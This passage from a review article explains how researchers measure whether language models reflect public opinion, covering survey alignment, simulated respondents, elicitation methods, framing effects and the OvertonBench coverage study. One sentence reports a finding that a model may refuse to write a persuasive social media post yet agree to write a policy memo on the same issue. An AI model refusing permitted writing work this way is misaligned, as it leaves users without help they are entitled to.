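Liu and colleagues also averaged the human distributions of all the countries and measured how well this average matched each country. For most countries, the average was closer to people's answers than DeepSeek-R1 was. A model can therefore score near 0.86 with little information specific to a country, because a fixed worldwide average would often have done better. This comparison used the model's default answers, however, and naming the country raised GPT-5's alignment with China from 0.835 to 0.895.

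More recent models also respond strongly when a prompt names a country. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 12 countries besides the United States. Asking the models to predict how a person from the country would answer reduced the average distance from people's answers from 0.343 to 0.270 for GPT-5.4, from 0.366 to 0.291 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.317 to 0.283 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and only from 0.312 to 0.293 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

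Each model gave a single answer per question, so its distance from people's answers could not be zero on questions where people disagreed. Changes in distance are therefore more informative than the distances themselves. The models improved most on religion, where countries differ in well-known ways. They improved little or got worse on trust in institutions and some questions about democracy. GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, perhaps because its default answers already resembled opinion there. Qwen3-235B got worse for both countries.

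Studies disagree on whether prompting a model in a survey's language brings its answers closer to those of the people surveyed. In Liu and colleagues' tests, using the survey's language improved a model's match with the country in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For example, GPT-5's alignment with China rose from 0.835 to 0.860 in Chinese, though its alignment with Germany fell slightly in German. Wedgwood and colleagues found that changing only the language moved three of their four models slightly further from the people interviewed in that language. Liu and colleagues compared percentages stated by the models with opinion in countries where the survey used one language, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues compared models' single answers with those of all speakers of a language, across countries. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

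The best evidence on 2026 models comes from Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. They asked Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to state percentages for ten World Values Survey items in 40 countries, and placed each country on a map that political scientists use to summarize the survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing tolerance, equality and participation.

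When the prompt named a country, the models placed it an average of 0.153 units (Gemini) to 0.238 units (Qwen) from its most recent surveyed position. The typical country lies 0.40 units from the center of the map, so the models captured real differences between countries. Without a country name, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units off. Accuracy varied by country, with an average error of 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand. Because the map uses average answers, a model could place a country correctly and still overstate or understate how much its people disagree.

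The models did worse on change over time. For each country, the past survey that best fit the model's answer was on average 4.5 years older than the latest survey for Gemini and 7.0 years older for Claude. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction since about 2000, the models reproduced roughly half to two-thirds of the movement. Six countries, including India and Japan, had reversed direction. Across these countries and the four models, only four of the 24 results reproduced both the turn and at least half of the distance.

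This delay is a problem for tests that rely on old surveys. *Necessary for What?* (November 2026) compares models including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 with OpinionQA respondents whom Pew surveyed in 2019. A model that reflected public opinion from seven years earlier would have an advantage on such data. A good score would show a match with Americans of 2019, which is useful for comparing methods but weak evidence about opinion in 2026.

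### Building a population from simulated viewpoints

A language model asked to answer once for a whole country tends to favor one option. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to avoid this by building a country's distribution from many simulated viewpoints, without using survey answers. For each question, their method selects relevant traits, which always include age and gender and sometimes education, religion or ethnicity. It combines these traits into groups and removes implausible combinations. A language model then writes a persona and several perspectives for each group. Finally, a model predicts an opinion distribution from each perspective, and the method averages these predictions within each group and then across groups.

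The researchers tested the method on 2,088 GlobalOpinionQA questions with answers from 131 countries, using four small open models with up to 14 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average Jensen–Shannon distance fell from 0.391 when they only named the country to 0.268 with the full method. The improvement with Mistral-7B was smaller, from 0.322 to 0.287. On the full set of questions, the method also beat Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that averages the predictions of models trained on text from different communities, by 13% to 25%.

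Modular Pluralism is a weak baseline. When Suh and colleagues tested it on OpinionQA, it was further from people's answers (0.285) than random answers were (0.178). The main results of Wu and colleagues do not include a random baseline or a worldwide average. Averaging many predictions spreads probability over more options, which by itself brings a model closer to a divided public. In 56.8% of the country-question pairs, no answer had more than 60% support, so part of the gain could come from this spread rather than from knowledge of any group.

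On the divided questions, the method was also more accurate about the answers other than the most popular one, which suggests that it did not scatter the extra probability at random. The researchers also used individual survey responses to reconstruct the opinions of 79% of the groups. With Qwen2.5-7B, writing several perspectives per group instead of one cut the average distance for these groups from 0.381 to 0.267, a proportional improvement close to that for whole countries. This suggests that the country scores had not improved merely because errors in different groups canceled out.

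Weighting the groups by their share of the population gave slightly worse estimates of national opinion than counting them all equally. Wu and colleagues found that predictions for larger groups had larger errors, so population weights gave more influence to less accurate predictions. The weights are also approximate because they come from multiplying separate national figures for each trait, which assumes that religion, education and age are unrelated.

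Training on survey data did better than Demographic Pluralism with one model, Mistral-7B. After training on part of GlobalOpinionQA, it had a distance of 0.217 on the remaining questions, against 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism. The same training did worse than Demographic Pluralism with the other three models, including Qwen2.5-7B, where its distance was 0.539.

### Whether models flatten or exaggerate national differences

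All the scores above compare a model with one population at a time. A simulation can do fairly well on them and still make countries too similar or too different. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure this separately. They first average the countries' distributions for each question, counting every country equally. Cultural divergence (CD) is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country's distribution and this midpoint:

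CD = average over questions q and countries c of JS(p_{c,q}, p̄_q)

Here p_{c,q} is country c's distribution on question q, and p̄_q is the average over countries. Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) is the simulated countries' divergence as a percentage of the real countries' divergence:

CDP = 100% × CD(simulated) / CD(people)

A value below 100% means that the simulation flattens the differences between countries, and a value above 100% means that it exaggerates them.

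The researchers first altered real survey data to see whether ordinary scores would detect flattening. They used six World Values Survey questions in six countries, including Argentina, India and the United States. They replaced each country's distribution with the six-country average, which removed all national differences. The resulting error was only 9.3% of the median error of the models' simulations. The models' errors were so large that ignoring nationality would have changed the score little by comparison.

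Chae and colleagues then had four open models, from Llama-2-13B (2023) to Qwen3.5-27B (2026), answer the values questions and a personality test as 300 simulated respondents per country. When the prompt said only where the respondent was born and lived, the simulated countries differed from each other far more than real ones, with CDP between 184% and 501%. Detailed personas with randomly chosen traits, beliefs and habits made the countries differ less than real ones, with CDP between 14% and 59%. A third method, which expanded one-line character sketches into profiles, came closer to human levels, at 44% to 99%.

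The method that scored as most accurate on ordinary measures was often the one that most reduced the differences between countries. For Qwen3.5-27B on the values questions, the detailed personas had the lowest average JS divergence from people, 0.085, but preserved only 27% of the difference between countries (CDP). Prompts that gave only the country had a divergence of 0.247 and a CDP of 439%, which means they exaggerated the difference more than fourfold. A researcher who wanted to estimate each country's percentages would choose the detailed personas, but they would be a poor basis for studying how countries differ.

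The persona design may explain part of the flattening. The researchers drew traits from the same list for every country, so the simulated Indians and Australians had similar backgrounds. The exaggeration under the simpler prompt may come from too little variety within each country. If nearly all 300 simulated respondents in each country choose the same option, two countries can only look identical or completely different.

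CDP measures only the size of the differences. If a simulation swapped the answers of India and Germany, its CDP would still be 100%. Chae and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside other scores and suggest checking separately whether the countries are in the right order.

The exaggeration they found may not extend to larger models or other ways of asking. When Daryani and colleagues named only the country, none of their four models placed countries significantly further apart than they were in the survey. Claude Opus 4.8 compressed differences on the traditional-secular axis to 65% of their real size, and Qwen3.6-Plus compressed those on the other axis to 77%. But Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages instead of simulating individuals, and compared averages instead of whole distributions, so better models alone may not explain the different results.

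## How the way of asking changes the measured opinions

Every survey score depends on how researchers obtain an opinion distribution from the model, which is called the elicitation method. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA originally used the probabilities a model assigned to the answer letters. Researchers can also collect many answers from the model, ask it to state percentages, or let it write freely and classify the text afterward. The same model can produce very different distributions under these methods, and even the order of the options can change the result.

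### Answer order and labels

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) examines the letter-probability method with 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey. The survey data cover about 3.2 million people, so the human percentages contain almost no sampling error. The questions cover facts such as sex, health insurance and employment. The 43 models tested range from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and include GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4.

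People's answers are much more evenly spread on some of these questions than on others. For example, they divide almost equally when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The base models' answers had about the same entropy on both questions. Their entropy depended mainly on model size, and larger models spread their probability more evenly whatever the question.

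Much of this pattern came from the answer labels. To measure "A-bias", the researchers presented the answers in every possible order, averaged the probability that a model gave to the letter A, and subtracted the probability expected if the model ignored labels. With three answers, the expected probability is one third, because each answer carries the letter A equally often. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and some of these chose the same letter nearly every time. Instruction tuning and RLHF did not remove it. People answering surveys tend to favor options near the top of a list, but the models favored the letter A even when it appeared elsewhere in the list.

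Pollsters deal with order effects by randomizing the order of the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues similarly averaged each model's answers over the possible orders. The base models' averaged answers were almost perfectly uniform on every question. The tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

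Randomizing the order of the answers removes order bias from the score, but a uniform average does not mean that the model represents an evenly divided public. A model that always chooses label A on the car-free streets question ignores the content of the answers. Its alignment with the residents is 0.65 when broad expansion comes first, and 0.35 when the list is reversed and label A means keeping access as it is. Averaging over all six orders gives each answer a third of the probability and raises the alignment to 0.85, even though the model never expressed an opinion on the question.

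### Why a model can seem close to one group

Near-uniform answers also make a model look closer to some groups than to others. A model that answers the street question at random has an alignment of 0.85 with the residents, but only 0.575 with a second group that splits 90/5/5. A researcher comparing the two scores might conclude that the model had learned the residents' views, although its answers contain no information about either group.

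Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data, where models appeared most similar to the populations whose answers were most evenly spread. They also found it in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, using the alignment measures from the original papers. In the Pew data, the most even answers came from people with low incomes among the income groups, moderates among the ideology groups, and Protestants and Catholics among the religious groups. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to these groups. The least even answers came from people aged 65 and over among the age groups and widowed people among the marital-status groups, and the models matched both poorly.

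This explanation is simpler than one based on whose writing was in the training data, and it fits the base models well. It is less complete for tuned models. Before the researchers randomized the order, Llama 2 (70B) Chat and two tuned Llama 3 models did not follow the pattern. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the apparent shift of tuned models toward liberal and wealthy groups could also result from answer biases. But text-davinci-003 usually gave nearly all its probability to the option that liberals preferred, which an even spread cannot explain, though a preference for certain labels or positions might.

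A claim that a model represents one group better than another therefore needs at least two checks. The result should hold when the answer options change order, and it should be stronger than the result that random answers give for the same groups.

### Letter probabilities, sequences and stated percentages

The letter-probability method can also underestimate how well a model can represent the distribution of human opinion. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three elicitation methods on the same questions: reading the probabilities of the answer letters, asking the model to write a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and asking it to state a percentage for each option.

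They used 100 of OpinionQA's contentious questions, with answers from Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people, and 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which countries disagreed strongly. They also built a dataset about books, because a person's taste in books reveals political or cultural values less directly. For this dataset, 346 people each read summaries of 26 books from a list of 235 and rated how likely they were to read each book.

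The prompts asked models to give the answers of a particular group. Some only named the group, and others also gave the group's real answer distributions on the five most similar questions. The table shows the total variation distance between the models' answers and people's, averaged over both kinds of prompt and all three datasets. Lower values are better, and a uniform distribution scored 0.363.

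| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

GPT-4 had the second-best result when it stated percentages and the worst when the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. Every model with a letter-probability score did worse than the uniform distribution by that method and better than it by the other two. The letter probabilities did badly partly because they were concentrated on one or two options.

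A simpler test looked for the same problem in a task that required no knowledge of public opinion. The researchers told a model the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to the letters H and T did not match the stated bias. Its answers matched the bias much better when it wrote 30 flips or stated the distribution. The prompt contained all the information the model needed, so the error came from how it produced a single answer.

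Meister and colleagues call the difference between describing a distribution and producing answers from it the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". They measure it as the percentage increase in error when a model writes a sequence instead of stating percentages:

gap = (error of the sequence / error of the stated percentages) − 1

The gap was 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Opus. Part of the gap comes from the short sequence, since even a sample of 30 answers from the true human distribution would have an average error of 0.115. The gap matters most to people who want simulated respondents. Meister and colleagues advise them to ask the model for percentages and then draw individual answers with a random number generator.

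The researchers also asked people to estimate each group's answers to the OpinionQA and book questions. Their estimates had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.219 for Opus when the models stated percentages on the same datasets. People are known to be poor at guessing the opinions of the opposing party, so the models' lower error does not show that they can replace a survey.

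Including a group's real answers to similar questions in the prompt improved the results of every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo and reduced stereotyping. When the prompt only named the group, the models greatly overstated Democrats' interest in reading the books. On average, 25% of simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a given book, compared with 12% of real Democrats, and 13% were "very unlikely", compared with 33%. A good score with example answers is harder to interpret, though, because some of the information about the group came from the prompt. The models adapted less well to groups on the book questions than on the political ones.

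Meister and colleagues found letter probabilities that were too concentrated, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found averaged answers that were too even. Both can be true of the same model. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, but that answer changes with the order of the options, the distribution for each order is concentrated, but the average across orders is spread out. The two studies also used different questions, and most of the very even distributions came from base models, which Meister and colleagues did not test.

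### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more or less varied. If a model gives answer y the probability P(y), then at temperature T it chooses that answer with probability:

P_T(y) = P(y)^(1/T) / Σ P(z)^(1/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the answers z. At a temperature near 0, the model almost always gives its most likely answer. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values make them more even. For example, a model that splits 99% to 1% between two answers would split about 91% to 9% at a temperature of 2. The ranking of the answers by probability stays the same, so raising the temperature can reduce overconfidence but cannot correct a model that favors the wrong answer.

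Meister and colleagues found that adjusting the letter probabilities in this way reduced GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, nearly as low as when the model stated percentages. Llama 3 (70B)'s error fell only from 0.495 to 0.469.

Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, tested the effect of temperature when sampling complete answers. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether texts were hateful, abusive or offensive, using 101 texts from each of three datasets that record several people's labels for each text. They drew ten answers per text at each of three temperatures and compared the results with percentages the model stated directly. The table gives the total variation distance from the human labels.

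| Dataset | Texts in full dataset on which all labelers agreed | Stated percentages | Sampled, temperature near 0 | Sampled, 0.8 | Sampled, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about Brexit | 69% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 86% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Texts from several domains | 42% | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Temperature made little difference. A high temperature helped most on the dataset with the most disagreement and slightly hurt on the one with the least, as expected, because it makes answers more varied regardless of how much people disagree.

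The choice of elicitation method mattered more. Sampling clearly beat stated percentages, the opposite of what Meister and colleagues reported. The results probably differ because of how much the people agreed. Sampling did better mainly on texts that everyone had labeled the same way, where GPT-3.5 Turbo gave consistent answers when sampled but stated a divided distribution when asked for percentages. Meister and colleagues deliberately chose contentious questions, on which consistent answers usually misrepresent the distribution of opinion. The human distributions in Pavlovic and Poesio's study are also rough, because only two to eight people labeled each text. Together, the two studies show that no elicitation method is best for all questions, and that a method's advantage may depend on how much the reference population disagrees.

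### Single answers and distributions in newer models

The way of asking still matters for models from 2025 and 2026. Chen and colleagues simulated survey respondents by asking models for single answers and for a probability for each option. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, with about 100 demographic profiles per question. The table shows the average JS divergence between the simulated and real answers.

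| Model | General Social Survey, single answers | General Social Survey, distributions | World Values Survey, single answers | World Values Survey, distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

Asking for distributions instead of single answers reduced the divergence for every model on both surveys. Llama 3.1's figure of 0.130 is unreliable, because 85% of its responses were unusable in that condition. On the General Social Survey, Llama 3.1 ranked best of the four models when asked for single answers and worst when asked for distributions.

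The improvement makes sense if a model usually gives the most likely answer for each profile. Suppose 60% of people in every demographic group support a policy. A model that predicts this perfectly but must choose one answer may say "support" for every profile, so the simulated population shows 100% support. If it states 60% each time, the total is correct. Llama 3.1 was the worst of the four at predicting individuals' answers, so its good result with single answers may have come from making more varied mistakes.

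Even the other models were not good at predicting individuals. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. The table was right 58.9% of the time on the General Social Survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched it when asked for distributions, and no model did better. On the World Values Survey, models asked for a single answer were right 14 to 22 percentage points less often than the table.

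Asking for distributions also did not reliably stop the models from tying opinions too closely to identity. On the General Social Survey, a demographic trait typically explained a larger share of the variation in the models' answers than in real people's answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median difference in that share was 0.081 with single answers and 0.104 with distributions. For Llama 3.3, it fell from 0.051 to 0.031.

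### Reasoning before answering

In the noodle experiment by Moon and colleagues, asking models to reason before answering made their match with people slightly worse, although reasoning improves performance on many other tasks. The average JS divergence across ten models rose from 0.264 when they answered immediately to 0.286 when they first reasoned freely and 0.290 when they followed a set structure. Moon and colleagues suggest that written reasoning commits a model to one justification and so narrows the range of its answers. This is plausible, but they did not report the spread of answers separately for each condition, so their results don't show whether the range narrowed.

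The human data also came from only 52 Koreans in their twenties. Presenting the same respondent profile as structured data instead of ordinary sentences reduced the divergence from 0.283 to 0.237, a larger effect than reasoning had.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) found no consistent effect of reasoning effort when six models answered a workplace questionnaire. Compared with minimal effort, high effort raised the overall scores of three models and lowered those of the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score, for instance, fell from 0.75 to 0.65. This study changed how much the models reasoned through a setting, while Moon and colleagues changed the instructions in the prompt, and the two studies used very different questionnaires. Researchers who report a score should therefore say whether the model reasoned first, but they cannot assume that reasoning makes the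 score better or worse.

### Whole questionnaires against a statistical model

The main experiment by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė is a harder test than matching the percentages on one question at a time. It used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work, their engagement and their attitudes to change. Each of 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received profiles of 100 of these employees and filled in the whole questionnaire for each one. Each profile had 11 details, such as age, role and sector.

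The researchers combined five measures into a score from 0 to 1. The match in answer frequencies and the match in correlations between questions each counted for 25% of the score. The other three measured whether related questions gave consistent results, whether attitudes toward change were linked to performance through engagement, as in the real data, and whether demographic groups differed in the right directions.

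The researchers compared the models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces how often people choose each answer and how their answers to different questions correlate. It contains no language model and does not process the questions' meaning. For a fair test, they fitted it only to answers from the 163 employees whom the language models were not simulating.

| Source of the answers | Score |
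|---|---|
| The same 100 employees' real answers | 0.886 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.824 |
| MiniMax-M3, the best language model | 0.814 |
| Average of the language models' answers for each person | 0.560 |

The copula had an important advantage because it was fitted to real answers to the same questionnaire, so a company with no survey data could not build one. The comparison is still useful to anyone who has a small survey and is deciding whether a language model would add anything. The order of the top two also depends on how the measures are weighted. MiniMax-M3 ranks clearly first if the link through engagement and the group differences count for more.

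MiniMax-M3 scored only 0.713 on answer frequencies alone, compared with 0.985 for the copula. It ranked first among the language models largely because it almost exactly matched the link between attitudes, engagement and performance. A model can therefore get a high overall score while matching the distribution of opinion poorly. The synthetic respondents also used too little of the answer scale. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers averaged 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for people. A simple classifier could nearly always distinguish questionnaires completed by a language model, even the best one, from real ones.

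The models reproduced group differences more accurately than those of Chen and colleagues. When the researchers changed a profile from manager to non-manager, or the reverse, the answers moved by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Models may therefore not exaggerate group differences on every subject, even though they did so for American political attitudes.

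D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, reach a more favorable conclusion by considering the different uses of a simulated survey separately. They gave four models the profiles of Europeans who answered a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about AI at work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the smallest errors about individuals, but other models sometimes came closer to the spread of the real answers. Several models ordered age and education groups much as the survey did, even when they got the levels wrong. The simulation might therefore help a researcher decide which groups to study, but could not replace the survey's percentages.

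### From survey answers to conversation

All these methods ask a model to answer a survey, which users rarely ask an assistant to do. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether this format affects the opinions that models express. They used the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, and found that most earlier studies using the test had forced models to choose one of its options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also varied with the wording of the instruction that forced a choice and with paraphrases of the questions, and changed again when the researchers asked for open-ended responses.

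Models can still have stable political leanings. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seldom changed their stance when a direct question was paraphrased, although several did on particular issues. Stances also differed clearly by developer. Only DeepSeek and Mistral supported China's construction of artificial islands, for example, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same position on every issue.

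Wording matters more when it suggests what the user thinks. Someone might call the street plan "car-free streets" or "a ban on cars", or ask why it will fail instead of whether it will. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested such changes on ten models. Switching between the terms that each side prefers moved a model's stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Questions that assumed one side was right moved it by 1.14 points, and the effect was particularly strong in free text. Changing only the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed ones. A neutrally worded survey question may therefore not show the stance a model takes with the many users who do not write neutrally.

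Röttger and colleagues took the criticism further in a 2026 study that replaced survey questions with realistic requests for help with writing. Eight models from four families took consistent and often one-sided stances on many issues, even when the requests were neutral. The type of text can also affect whether a model agrees to help, which a multiple-choice test cannot detect. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which applies the approach to Swedish politics, cites their finding that a model may refuse to write a persuasive social media post but agree to write a policy memo on the same issue.

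Free text is also difficult to measure because someone has to judge the stance of each response. Röttger and colleagues used another language model, Llama 3.1, to rate the responses, according to *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026). Because a rating model's political leanings could affect its ratings, *Templated or fully synthetic?* uses the majority vote of three models, one each from China, the European Union and the United States. Its scale runs from fully supporting one side to fully supporting the other, with neutral or ambivalent responses in the middle. A response that presents both sides in detail could therefore get the same rating as one with almost no content.

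Even two structured tests can give different results. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire with 48 real Swiss referendums and concludes that a model's measured political lean depends on the test. On the questionnaire, the leading models were all center-left. The researchers counted answers they could not interpret as neutral, which can make a model look more moderate than its usable answers are.

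A survey score is most informative about tasks that resemble the survey. A model that accurately states the percentages for many groups and questions, including new questions whose results could not have been in its training data, can help estimate public opinion. But the score is weak evidence of what the model tells someone who asks for advice. A model could correctly state how residents are split on car-free streets and still argue for broad expansion to everyone who asks.

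Neither a poor score nor a good one shows which views a model will express in conversation. GPT-4's letter probabilities were worse than random answers, although its stated percentages were fairly accurate, and its written replies could not be predicted from either result. To find out which views a model expresses, researchers have to collect its replies to the kinds of requests people make, repeat the requests with different wordings, and record which views appear and how often. They can then check whether the replies cover the main positions.

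## A human study of whether people find their views in model answers

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked more than a thousand Americans whether model responses represented their views. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, measures the share of viewpoints on a question whose holders feel that a response represents them. Other benchmarks, such as the one in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, extract the views from text.

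### How the study worked

The researchers recruited 1,208 English-speaking participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and matched the sample to the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Fifteen of the study's 60 questions concern US political issues such as gun control, tariffs and the death penalty. The other 45 come from PRISM, a dataset of more than 2,000 questions written by people from many countries, which also records who those people were and how they rated models' responses. These 45 range from "Do you believe in God?" to "Is piracy theft?"

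The researchers chose questions on which people disagree. They started with 30 political questions, ran a pilot study with 100 people, and dropped the questions that produced near-consensus or mostly neutral answers, or that people considered unimportant. They picked the PRISM questions by hand, looking for neutral wording and topics that need no special knowledge. The scores therefore describe only how models handle contested questions.

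Each participant answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. Participants wrote their view in 75 to 300 characters, then read responses from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each represented their perspective. Finally, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people. The earliest participants had few statements to vote on, so the researchers supplied some from the pilot study and had a language model write others for the PRISM questions.

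For each question, the researchers identified viewpoints by grouping people who had voted alike, using a method adapted from Polis, an online tool for public deliberation. The number of groups varied by question, averaging 9.6 for the political questions and 7.1 for the PRISM ones. The participants' votes determine which opinions belong together, so no language model has to interpret what they wrote.

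### The coverage score

A response covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. The coverage of model M's response to question x is the share of viewpoints that it covers:

Coverage(M, x) = (1 / |W(x)|) Σ 1{y ∈ M(x)}

Here W(x) is the set of viewpoints, and the sum adds 1 for each viewpoint y that the response covers. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. This treats a view held by three people the same as one held by fifty, so the researchers also report a version weighted by p(y), the share of participants who hold each view:

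Weighted coverage(M, x) = Σ p(y) · 1{y ∈ M(x)}

On gun control, for example, the participants formed six groups. If a response represents only the 61% who want stricter laws and the 5% who accept some regulation but affirm the right to bear arms, it covers two of the six viewpoints and scores 0.33 unweighted and about 0.66 weighted. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores in the study, and the other seven models covered none of the viewpoints.

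Taking a middle position differs from covering both sides, because a compromise is a separate position that people on either side may not feel represents them. In an example from Poole-Dayan and colleagues about carbon emissions, 49 people wanted strict rules, 8 wanted to let companies emit, and 3 wanted regulation balanced against economic costs. O4-mini argued for strict rules and covered only the group of 49. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balanced approach and covered only the group of 3. Each response covered one of the three groups, so both score 0.33 unweighted, but weighting by group size gives O4-mini 0.82 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.05.

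### Viewpoints held by one person

The full results include a fourth viewpoint on carbon emissions that the illustration omits. The weighted scores in the full results fit a total of 61 participants, one more than the illustration shows, so the fourth group apparently contained one person. Including that person lowers both models' unweighted scores from 0.33 to 0.25 but barely changes their weighted scores.

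Such groups can dominate the unweighted score. On gay conversion therapy, the 61 participants formed 13 groups. The published scores imply that two groups contained 50 people and each of the other eleven contained one. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only the two large groups, so its weighted score was 0.82 but its unweighted score was 0.15. The researchers had allowed groups of one when they searched for the grouping that best separated the participants.

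One person in 60 probably doesn't amount to the "significant swaths of the population" in Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer. Which rare views appear at all also depends heavily on chance. If 1% of Americans hold a view, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of including nobody who holds it. Wu and Bodhwani point out a related problem. When a system combines several perspectives with equal weights, splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. The weighted score is much less sensitive to such splits.

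Averaging the ratings also makes small groups easier to cover in some cases. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of giving a response a 5 and a 40% chance of giving it a 2. A large group's average would be about 3.8, too low to count as covered, although most of its members feel fully represented. A group of one would have a 60% chance of counting as covered. The paper's formal definition requires only that a majority of a viewpoint's holders feel represented, so the response would cover the large group under that definition.

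The groups reflect real differences in how people voted. On average, people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and disapproved of 6%. For statements from other groups, they approved of 49% and disapproved of 38%. Part of this difference arises because the researchers formed the groups from the same votes. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well groups separate, averaged 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, which indicates moderate separation.

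To test the cutoff of 4, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recalculated the results with four lower values, down to 3.6, but no higher ones. The top three models stayed the same on the full set of questions. The unweighted rankings typically had a Kendall correlation of 0.64 with the original, meaning about 5 of the 28 pairs of models changed order. The scores also depend on the cutoff, since lowering it can only raise coverage.

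### Results

The table gives the human-rated scores, adjusted for question difficulty. All eight models date from late 2024 or the first half of 2025.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political questions | PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
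| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 in the paper's summary, far below the maximum of 1. All the models scored above 0.169, the score for covering exactly one viewpoint on every question.

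The models do less well against the weighted baseline. A response that covered only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Its lead of 0.006 is much smaller than its 95% confidence interval, which is about 0.10 wide. The researchers suggest that models often miss the largest group because its members disagree about whether a response represents them, which fits the effect of averaging described above.

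Poole-Dayan and colleagues also counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight responses covered it. This raised the score to 0.687, or 0.768 weighted, which they take as a rough guide to what combining existing models could achieve. This estimate may be too optimistic, because a small group has eight chances to produce a high average. Also, someone who gave a 4 to a response that took their side might give a lower rating to a combined response that also argued the opposite.

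The overall ranking is weak evidence that one model is more pluralistic than another. Only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average on the unweighted score (p = 0.016), and that difference would not be significant after a standard correction for testing eight models, which requires p below about 0.006.

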